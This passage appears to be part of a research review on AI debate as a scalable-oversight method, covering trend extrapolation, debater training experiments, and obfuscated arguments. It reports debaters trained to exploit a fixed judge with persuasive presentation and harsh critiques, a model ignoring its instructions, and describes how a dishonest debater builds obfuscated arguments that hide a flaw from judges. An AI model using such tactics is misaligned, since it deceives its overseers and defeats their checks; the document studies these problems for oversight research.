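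The models in that paper answered questions alone, so it is unclear whether debates behave the same way, though they could. Stronger debaters might help the judge on easy questions, where the honest side can explain the answer, and mislead it on hard ones, where the dishonest side's mistakes are harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues found a flat trend on tasks without hidden text, but they combined five tasks and didn't separate the questions by difficulty, so the trend could reflect either no effect or two opposite effects that cancel out. Researchers could check this with little work by sorting the existing debates into difficulty bands.

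### Hard questions that are easy to grade

Researchers need an answer key, so they often choose hard questions whose answers are easy to check. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles as the hardest tasks they could find with a single answer that can be checked automatically. They rejected most other benchmarks because models had nearly solved them or the labels were unreliable. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics in their 2026 training experiments, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference.

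The questions that debate is meant for are rarely like this. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research, and judgments that trade one value against another. Elasky and colleagues describe tasks such as experimental design, where a proposal can contain a hidden confounding factor.

A question that is easy for the researcher to grade is probably also easier for the honest debater to win. For example, a critic can show that a program is wrong by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that case. A critic can also describe a confounding factor in an experiment, but the judge still has to decide how much it matters. Debate error may therefore be lower on hard questions that are easy to grade than on others that are equally hard to solve. It could sometimes be higher instead, because contest problems often include deliberate traps.

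Researchers also select questions that people agree on. Khan and colleagues kept only story questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. This made their answer key reliable but excluded any question on which careful readers disagreed, and a supervisor would often want help with those questions.

If researchers keep the disputed questions, the answer key will contain more mistakes. Suppose a judge's true error rate is 5% at every difficulty, but the key is wrong for 1% of easy questions and 8% of hard ones. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, the measured error would be 5.9% on easy questions and 12.2% on hard ones. Debate error would appear to double even though only the key had become worse. This is a practical concern because transcripts of debates that Elasky and colleagues ran on another coding benchmark exposed mismatches between the written tasks and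 the tests used to grade them.

Researchers could avoid part of the selection problem by holding debates about questions that nobody can answer yet, such as the outcome of an experiment in progress, and grading the debates when the result arrives. They would have to wait for each result, and the data would still leave out questions that never get a clear answer.

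## Do the trends hold once debaters are trained to win?

Almost every trend described so far comes from models that researchers prompted to argue, but debate is meant as a training method. Training rewards a debater thousands of times for whatever wins the judge's vote, so a trend measured before training may not hold afterward. In the few experiments that have trained debaters, judges sometimes became more accurate and sometimes became much less accurate.

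### What prompting can miss

Buhl and colleagues recognize in their safety case that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters close to their best possible play. How debaters behave before they reach that point depends on the protocol. In the newer protocol by Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that a debater does best by being honest whatever its opponent does. In the older prover-estimator protocol, each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train, presumably because the best way to play doesn't change as the opponent learns. The training experiments so far have used simpler formats with neither guarantee.

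Prompted models also rarely produce unusual tactics. If a misleading tactic appears in one speech out of 10,000, a debater that picks the best of 32 drafts has a 0.3% chance of drafting it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, generated 512 debates at every training step, so 100 steps would produce the tactic about five times, and each win would make it more common. They point out that training can also gradually produce behavior that the original model would almost never show.

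### Two early experiments that disagreed

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY's stories using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's and was rewarded according to how far the judge leaned toward its answer. The debaters got better at winning, but judge accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters' ratings rose.

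Accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps when Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well. He tested successive versions of the judge on the same pool of debaters, so the gain came from the judge. Another judge, trained on the same questions but without any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

A year later, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on debates against itself. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and training made it favor the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained on human verdicts, partly because the standard version agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time. The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

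| | Radhakrishnan | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Claude 2 | Llama 3 8B |
| Judge | Claude 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Test questions | 500 | 433 |
| Gain in debater rating | About 100 points | About 270 points |
| Amount of quotation during training | Roughly constant | Nearly doubled |
| Judge accuracy as debaters improved | No strong trend | Up 4 points |

The first rating gain comes from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk that covered Radhakrishnan's experiments. The second is the gain on the chess rating scale that corresponds to an 82.5% win rate.

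The two results may not conflict. A 4-point rise in accuracy over 270 rating points is about 1.5 points per hundred. If the same slope held in Radhakrishnan's experiment, accuracy would have risen by about 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points on 500 questions. The rating scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the earlier experiment could easily have missed the later one's trend.

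A difference in quoting is another likely reason, since the judge sees the story only through quotes. Arnesen's small model learned to quote much more, while Claude 2 may have been quoting enough from the start. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak. That seems doubtful for the debaters, since an 8-billion-parameter model was enough in the later experiment, but it may be true of the judge, since the later judge was considerably stronger.

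Whether the debaters could answer each other is one difference that probably didn't matter. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges did just as well after a single turn, when no rebuttal was possible. In the same study, judges were 77% accurate with debate, 75% when they read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. So most of the benefit came from having evidence for both sides, and very little from refutation, which debate's theory depends on. The upward trend might therefore not carry over to tasks where one debater has to expose the other's mistake.

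The 4-point rise may also be less certain than it looks. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but a 4-point change could not produce so small a value from one verdict on each of 433 questions. The test presumably includes repeated debates on the same questions, and if it treats them as independent, it overstates the certainty. Co-author Julian Michael said of the field as a whole, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), that models weren't yet very good at judging or debating and that debate would probably need as much investment as ordinary training on human feedback.

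### Training against a weaker judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used neither hidden text nor assigned sides. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition-style mathematics problem as Alice and argued as Bob that Alice's solution was wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline runs, Alice had no opponent. Another run rewarded her directly from the answer key, to show roughly how much improvement was possible.

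Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined as she learned to exploit the judge. With Bob as a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there for many more steps. The answer-key run reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was truly higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

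To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its error rate is 15% and the coefficient is 0.58. If Alice then learns to be more convincing in general, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. The error rate rises only to 21%, but the coefficient drops to 0.34. A curve fitted to the error rate alone would understate how much worse the judge had become.

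In the baseline runs, the coefficient fell steadily. Alice came to rely on presentation designed to sway the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, one such behavior appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the coefficient held steady for much longer, and Alice's solutions late in training didn't show the same behavior.

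Accuracy under debate leveled off after about 40% of the training steps, still below the accuracy of the answer-key run. The win rate can stay steady while both players improve at the same pace, so the team tested for continued learning by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly 25% of the steps and Alice after about 40%, and there was no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies.

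The debaters may have stopped improving because this judge gave them little more to learn from, so the plateau is not evidence that they reached the best possible play, which the theory requires. In a separate experiment, the team trained Bob with the answer key, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When his reward depended instead on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because its verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

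### The default outcome

These results depended on limiting Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could reason privately at any length. In the early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. In their post about the study, they also suggest that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it.

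A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make Bob honest. He still padded real objections with emphatic, superficial appeals, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The team tolerates this because only Alice's first answer matters after training, and they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side regardless.

Bob's disregard for his instructions casts doubt on trends based on prompted models. The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but she learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The prompt largely determines how an untrained debater argues, so if training removes the prompt's influence, a trend measured across prompted debaters is based on behavior that may not last.

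### When verdicts get worse and answers get better

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller models, using Qwen3-30B for both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a solver without a critic and one trained on the answer key. In the longer of their two debate formats, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. A stronger judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly. They ran each setup only once, so the details may not repeat.

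The solver could still learn from a worsening judge because the training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so the judge only had to favor correct solutions over wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 75% of the wrong ones. Its error rate is 23%. If the critic then drives these acceptance rates down to 20% and 5%, the error rate rises to 65%, but the acceptance rate is still 15 percentage points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

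Debate error and the trained model's errors can therefore move in opposite directions. A safety argument depends on the trained model's errors, so extrapolating debate error could make the forecast far too pessimistic.

### Training as a third axis

Any fit should include the amount of training as a third variable, alongside question difficulty and the capability gap. In the baseline runs, accuracy rose and then fell as training went on, even though the problems, judge and starting model stayed fixed. A fit without this variable would treat that change as noise.

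How quickly a judge's verdicts worsen as debaters are trained may matter more than how accurate they are at the start. This could explain why a rebuttal made up for so much when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge started out less accurate than the normal judge but worsened at a similar rate. Measuring error only before training would have shown a large gap between the two setups.

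Training steps are a poor unit for this axis. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent half of each batch training Bob, so Alice got much less training in 100 steps than in the baseline. A debater's win rate against a fixed early version of itself would be easier to compare across runs, although it would also include wins gained by misleading the judge.

A single number also doesn't show which side has improved. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) varied the optimization pressure on each side separately, using best-of-N sampling instead of training. On programming problems, selecting solutions for their appeal to the judge lowered accuracy. Adding a prompted critic removed this effect, and also optimizing the critic made no detectable difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn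 was no better than no critic. Their result deserves more weight because best-of-N sampling can't teach a model a tactic that works across questions, and Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions. Still, the disagreement is a reason to record the optimization pressure on each side separately.

Exploits may also generalize better than skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill learned from the answer key carried over to unseen problems much less well than before, while the ability to please the judge fell only slightly. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. They didn't test whether this holds from easy problems to hard ones. If it does, a model trained on easy questions could still exploit the judge on hard questions, even though much of its skill wouldn't carry over.

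A trend over training can show when a judge begins to fail and whether changing the rules delays the failure. Researchers need several independent runs to establish this, because successive versions from one run share a history and tend to agree. They could then fit a curve to the first third of training and check whether it predicts the rest. A curve fitted to the rising part of the baseline runs would fail this check. Even a curve that passed would cover only the tactics debaters had found by the end of the run, which might not include obfuscated arguments.

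## When does an obfuscated argument first become feasible?

An obfuscated argument becomes feasible when a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the flaw, and the judge can't tell it from a sound argument of similar length. The feasibility threshold is the question difficulty or debater capability at which this first happens. No published experiment has found this threshold for AI debaters. The evidence so far comes from debates between people, worked examples, and proofs about idealized debaters.

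### Physics problems with a hidden mistake

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They chose judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. For example, cross-examination made it harder for a debater to use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant. Obfuscated arguments were still a problem after these changes.

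Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument starts with an answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge wrongly accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false claims to build on.

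A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is hard to find. Suppose both debaters know that a claim F is false, but neither knows how a coin flipped yesterday landed. The dishonest debater replaces F with two statements: "The coin landed heads" and "If the coin landed heads, then F." Together they imply F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if the coin landed tails and the second is false if it landed heads, so neither debater can tell which one is false.

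The dishonest debater can split both statements again using new facts that nobody knows, and Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the four resulting statements is false. Each further round doubles the number of statements without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and 1,023 of them are true. Questioning the dishonest debater won't reveal the false one, because the debater doesn't know which one it is either.

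A judge would be suspicious if an argument about icebergs relied on a coin flip, so an obfuscated argument is built from sub-claims that an honest debater might plausibly make. In the physics arguments built this way, nothing in the early branches indicated which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every statement.

The honest arguments did not look clearly better to the judge. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them. Each had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded, and a mistake in any one of many statements could have undermined the conclusion. When the debaters reached statements simple enough to judge, they barely disagreed. Their widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which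 is probably too much to ask.

The honest debater could respond by arguing that the approach looks suspicious. A physicist may well sense that a certain way of setting up a problem will make it messy. But that sense comes from solving many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

These debates show that the problem can arise, but not how often. The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the flawed arguments. Barnes has since suggested that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In free-form debates, it was also less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest side, which already had easier ways to confuse the judge.

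### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but today's computers can't find the two factors in a reasonable time with any published method.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which. If it could, it could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X, which nobody can do. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong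 without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments that the judge can't discount in this way, and note that some incorrect proofs have passed as correct for years.

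*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to show that a debater is claiming knowledge it doesn't have. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no when the answer is yes, the honest debater can prove it wrong. But the copy could say that it doesn't know. The post also gives a problem for which it is hard to produce even one question with a known answer, so the method can't work for every problem.

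### Three conditions

For an obfuscated argument to win a debate, three conditions have to hold:

1. The dishonest debater can build the argument.
2. The honest debater can't find the flaw.
3. The judge can't tell the argument from a sound one.

The factoring argument is easy to build and practically impossible to refute, but it probably fails because the judge can learn to distrust it. Debate error could therefore stay low even when two of the conditions hold. The feasibility threshold is the point where the last condition begins to hold, and which condition comes last could vary by subject.

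Building an obfuscated argument may be harder than the factoring example suggests. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the argument must spread the probability of error over many steps. This is easy with prime factors, but someone lying about the meaning of a foreign text might soon contradict themselves.

In reply, the post's author suggested that weak forms of obfuscation are common. When someone asks for the best of something, for example, a debater can offer the best answer it has found so far, knowing that a longer search might find a better one. An opponent with more resources would usually win such a debate, so researchers could give each side extra resources in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is harder to deal with because a debater makes no useful partial progress before finding a factor.

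### Fifty checks and one flaw

Suppose the honest debater knows that its opponent's argument contains exactly one fatal flaw but has no idea which step it is in. The honest debater has time to check 50 steps and always recognizes the flaw if it checks the right one. In an argument of N steps, where N is at least 50, its chance of missing the flaw is 1 − 50/N.

| Steps in the argument | Flawed steps | Chance that 50 checks find no flaw |
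|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 1 | 0% |
| 60 | 1 | 17% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, the last column also gives the debate error rate. With one flaw, the error rate is exactly zero for arguments of up to 50 steps, then rises steeply. It rises because longer arguments can't be checked in full, while the debaters and the judge stay the same.

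The last row shows that a long argument isn't always a problem. If the conclusion can only be wrong when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, then 50 random checks will find a flaw about 99.5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could find their way to the flaw in enormous arguments, but they now think we may only be able to trust an argument that is small enough to search at random, or robust enough that it can't be wrong without containing many flaws.

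In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge needs to read when the debaters have unlimited ability. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's location and checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. But this works only if the second debater can find the wrong step. An obfuscated argument prevents that, which makes it a bigger obstacle than the judge's time.

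An older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, so the honest opponent can read all of it. This is practical only when the argument is short enough to write out. In the invented example, the protocol would work below the threshold and become increasingly impractical above it.

### How a wider capability gap moves the threshold

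A wider capability gap can make the argument longer, because an expert may reach a conclusion in a few steps that a layperson can't follow until each is broken into smaller ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that such a breakdown is always possible in principle, because human judgment and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But this slowdown can still be enormous. If the number of steps is squared, an argument that takes an AI system 1,000 steps takes the judge a million. When a model relies on a rule of thumb learned from its training data, a full justification might be about as long as the data.

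Stronger debaters may also be better at finding flaws, which would move the threshold the other way. Suppose an argument takes 20 steps in the debaters' own terms and contains one flaw once they have broken it down for the judge.

| Small steps needed for each original step | Total steps | Chance of missing the flaw with 50 checks | With 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
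| 50 | 1,000 | 95% | 50% |

If we widen the gap by choosing a weaker judge, we move down the table without making the honest debater any better at checking, so obfuscation gets easier. If we widen it by strengthening both debaters, we may also move to the right, and obfuscation could get harder. We therefore can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether we have passed the threshold.

The dishonest debater gets stronger too, and might use its extra ability to write longer arguments. In the formal-logic recipe, ten more rounds multiply the number of steps by 1,024, which would cancel a thousandfold improvement in checking. The dishonest debater only has to write the steps on the branch under discussion. This seems to favor the dishonest side, although in most subjects it would be hard to keep producing relevant, plausible sub-claims for that long.

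Extra ability also helps the honest debater less if the debater's knowledge doesn't match the steps of the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out a step-by-step argument for a layperson in a reasonable time. A more capable model may know more answers of this kind without getting better at finding the wrong step in a long argument against them. Whether stronger debaters raise or lower the threshold depends partly on whether they become better at checking explicit reasoning or only at recognizing the right answer. No experiment has measured these two abilities separately as the length of the argument increases.

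### What prover–estimator debate proves

In prover–estimator debate, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. The estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims, then the prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The rewards depend on how far off the estimator was, and the prover gains only if it got the direction right. A human judges the final sub-claim.

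Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that sub-claim into ten parts in the same way, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance of being false, and the error shrinks to 1 point. The prover earns very little because it knows no better than the estimator where the flaw is.

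Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- **When the prover is honest**, can answer all its own sub-claims and has an argument with sensitivity of at most ρ, it can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **When the prover is sometimes dishonest**, some estimator strategy limits its average earnings to about the share of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1).

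Honesty therefore earns more reward, but the difference can be small. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256 per debate, and one that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.9/256. The gap between these bounds is roughly 0.0004, and a training process would need a great many debates to detect a difference that small.

The estimator strategy may also be hard to find. The proof shows that a fairly small one exists, but it constructs the strategy by repeatedly comparing the estimates with the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure in practice. The bound on the strategy's size grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, and going from three sub-claims to ten multiplies one factor in the bound by about 2 million.

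### Stable and unstable arguments

If each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from those answers has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is the sensitivity. Suppose a drug works if most studies of it are sound and favorable, and two-thirds of them are. Overturning the conclusion would require flaws in at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so the sensitivity is 4. For a chain of reasoning that fails if any step fails, the sensitivity equals the number of steps.

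This matches the earlier calculation. If one flaw can ruin a 1,000-step argument, the argument has a sensitivity of 1,000, and each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. If it takes 100 flaws to ruin the argument, the sensitivity is 10 and each check has a 1 in 10 chance of finding one.

The newer protocol by Li and colleagues uses this fact directly. The first debater breaks a claim into parts and answers each one. The second can either win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive, or pick a part at random for the next round, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the first debater claims that two-thirds of the studies support its conclusion and the conclusion is false, a randomly chosen favorable study has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being one that it lied about. The rules don't allow it to rest its conclusion on 50 of 99 studies,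 because one bad study could overturn the result and the opponent would have to check all 50.

Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in ρ^d, so the second debater may need about ρ^d attempts to have a good chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what the human judge thinks is to ask. This gives a rough limit on how deep an argument can be and still be checked. If there is time for 10,000 checks and the sensitivity ρ is 4, six rounds are feasible (4,096 checks) but seven are not (16,384). If ρ is 50, even three rounds would take 125,000 checks, which is well over the limit.

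### How much do the proofs change?

The main theorem of prover–estimator debate was wrong as first released. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in a revision dated July 23, 2026 that they had defined stability using the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim alone and allows the errors to be correlated in any way. The debate-based safety case relied on the protocol before this correction.

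The correction doesn't change the protocol's basic trade-off, which is to lose some true claims in order to keep out false ones.

Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Barnes praised the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the problem was always to tell a sound but delicate argument from an obfuscated one. A judge could already avoid being fooled by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then refuse many good ones. People who worried mainly about false claims winning do have good reason to be reassured, because the proof shows that an estimator with comparable resources can stop such claims without finding the flaw.

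Both views seem reasonable. The practical question is how many important claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that claims supported by many pieces of noisy evidence will often have them, while mathematical proofs usually won't. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. Research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, are harder to classify because it isn't clear what independent evidence for them would look like.

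These protocols would replace one kind of mistake with another. Past the threshold, the judge in an ordinary debate accepts false claims, whereas prover–estimator debate would reject true claims that have no stable argument. An experimenter with an answer key would count both as errors, so the measured error rate could still rise past the threshold, even though rejecting a true claim is much less dangerous than accepting a false one.

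### Abrupt changes in other theories of debate

Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe other ways in which debate could suddenly become more or less effective. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) models two debaters that know different things. If the better one can achieve a score K alone, and the other has extra relevant knowledge worth η, debate improves the score by

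√(K² + η²) − K.

With K at 0.6, extra knowledge of 0.06 gives a benefit of only 0.003. Doubling the extra knowledge to 0.12 roughly quadruples the benefit, to 0.012. Once the extra knowledge is much larger than K, the benefit grows in proportion to it. The formula describes a smooth curve, although Young calls this a phase transition. It also predicts no benefit from debates between copies of the same model. Many experiments have used such debates successfully, which is consistent with the formula because it leaves out the judge's ignorance, the main thing those debates had to overcome.

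Young does find a sharp threshold when the best answer combines knowledge from both debaters. Suppose that answer scores 0.9, the debaters can reach only 0.6 if both hold back, and each gets a bonus for arguing strategically instead of contributing. Both contribute if the bonus is below 0.3, but just above 0.3 both hold back and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. A small change in incentives can therefore produce a large change in results by making the debaters switch strategies, though this example doesn't involve obfuscated arguments.

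The other paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), studies a model that learns from debates when the judge is sometimes wrong and the model sees only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. Suppose the best possible learner would make d mistakes if every verdict were right. For some problems, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers and k of them are wrong, it can keep the total to k plus terms on the order of √(kd) + d. If d is 20 and k is 100, that is roughly 165 mistakes with the unstated constants set to 1, while the learner that relies on debates might make on the order of 2,000.

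Just past the feasibility threshold, obfuscated arguments may win only a few debates, but if training behaves like these constructed problems, those few wrong verdicts could cause many more wrong answers from the trained model. In Wells and colleagues' training experiment, however, the solver kept improving while the judge's verdicts got worse. That judge still favored correct solutions over wrong ones, whereas Lechner and colleagues allow the judge's errors to fall wherever they do the most damage. Errors caused by obfuscated arguments could be closer to those Lechner and colleagues allow, since a dishonest debater would learn to use such arguments wherever they work.

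## Would a trend fitted on easier cases give warning of that threshold?

If obfuscated arguments win no debates below the feasibility threshold, a trend fitted there can't give warning of it. The measured error rate would be the same whether the threshold was just past the last measurement, was far past it, or didn't exist. A warning would have to come from another measure that starts to change below the threshold, or from an experiment designed to cross it.

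### A break outside the data

We can write the debate error rate at a given difficulty or capability gap x as the sum of two parts:

E(x) = s(x) + h(x).

The smooth part, s(x), comes from ordinary mistakes, such as a judge misreading a sentence, and the fitted trend estimates it. The hidden part, h(x), is the extra error from obfuscated arguments, and it is zero until x reaches the threshold T. Beyond T, a share q of the questions admit obfuscated arguments, and the judge errs on those questions at a different rate g, so

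h(x) = q × (g − s(x)).

Suppose the trend predicts an error rate of 10% at the gap we care about, but this gap is past the threshold, so 30% of the questions allow obfuscated arguments and the judge can only guess on them. The judge errs on a tenth of the other 70%, which contributes 7 percentage points, and on half of the 30%, which contributes 15. The true error rate is 22%, more than twice the forecast. If the obfuscated arguments persuaded the judge 80% of the time instead of half, it would be 31%.

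Suppose we measure error at gaps of 100, 200 and 300 rating points, and T is above 300. Because h is zero at all three gaps, the measurements don't depend on T, q or g, so every value of T above 300 makes the results equally likely. Running 50,000 debates at each gap instead of 500 would narrow the interval around the forecast of 10%, but the true rate would still be 22%.

The results do show no large break inside the tested range. Suppose we began with a 50% chance that there is a threshold between gaps of 100 and 600, equally likely to be in each of the five 100-point intervals. Seeing no break up to 300 rules out two of the five, which lowers the chance from 50% to 30 in 80, or about 38%. The remaining probability is still spread evenly over the three untested intervals.

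A real threshold may be less sharp, with a few questions admitting obfuscated arguments earlier than the rest. Suppose that 1% of questions already admit them at a gap of 300, and that the judge guesses on those and errs on 5% of the others. The overall error rate is then 5.45% instead of 5%. We would need roughly 10,000 debates to make this difference twice the standard error, even if we knew that the error rate on the other questions was exactly 5%.

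Reading the transcripts might work better. In 500 debates, this judge would make about 27 mistakes, two or three of them because of obfuscated arguments. In each of those two or three, the honest debater would have insisted that the conclusion was wrong without being able to name the faulty step.

Some formulas for fitting trends allow for bends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposed one that predicted held-out results better than four older formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, but most of the paper's plots cover the region around a single bend. Its successor, in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, could forecast a task on which small networks make no visible progress for several hundred training steps, but each measurement was an average over more than 100 training runs. Even in a simulation without noise, the forecast was accurate only if the fitted points came close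 enough to the bend. Debate researchers seldom have 100 repeated runs to average, and they don't know where the bend is.

### Sudden changes in earlier AI systems

The possibility of a break deserves more weight if AI systems have often changed abruptly before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models seemed to do so. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved on the same test only at 68 billion, so the threshold in one family of models didn't show where it would be in another.

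Another of their examples shows that a flat trend can mislead. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google later got above-chance results by scaling its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had suggested.

The closest parallel to debate is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They trained agents in four simulated settings with nine flawed reward functions that only approximated the true goal. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size while the flawed reward rose.

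In one case, the agents controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway and were rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in those cars stuck. The smaller agents' results gave little warning of this, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every such failure. Debaters trained to win votes could likewise switch strategy once they were able to build obfuscated arguments. Their win rate against an honest opponent would then rise, and the judge's accuracy would fall.

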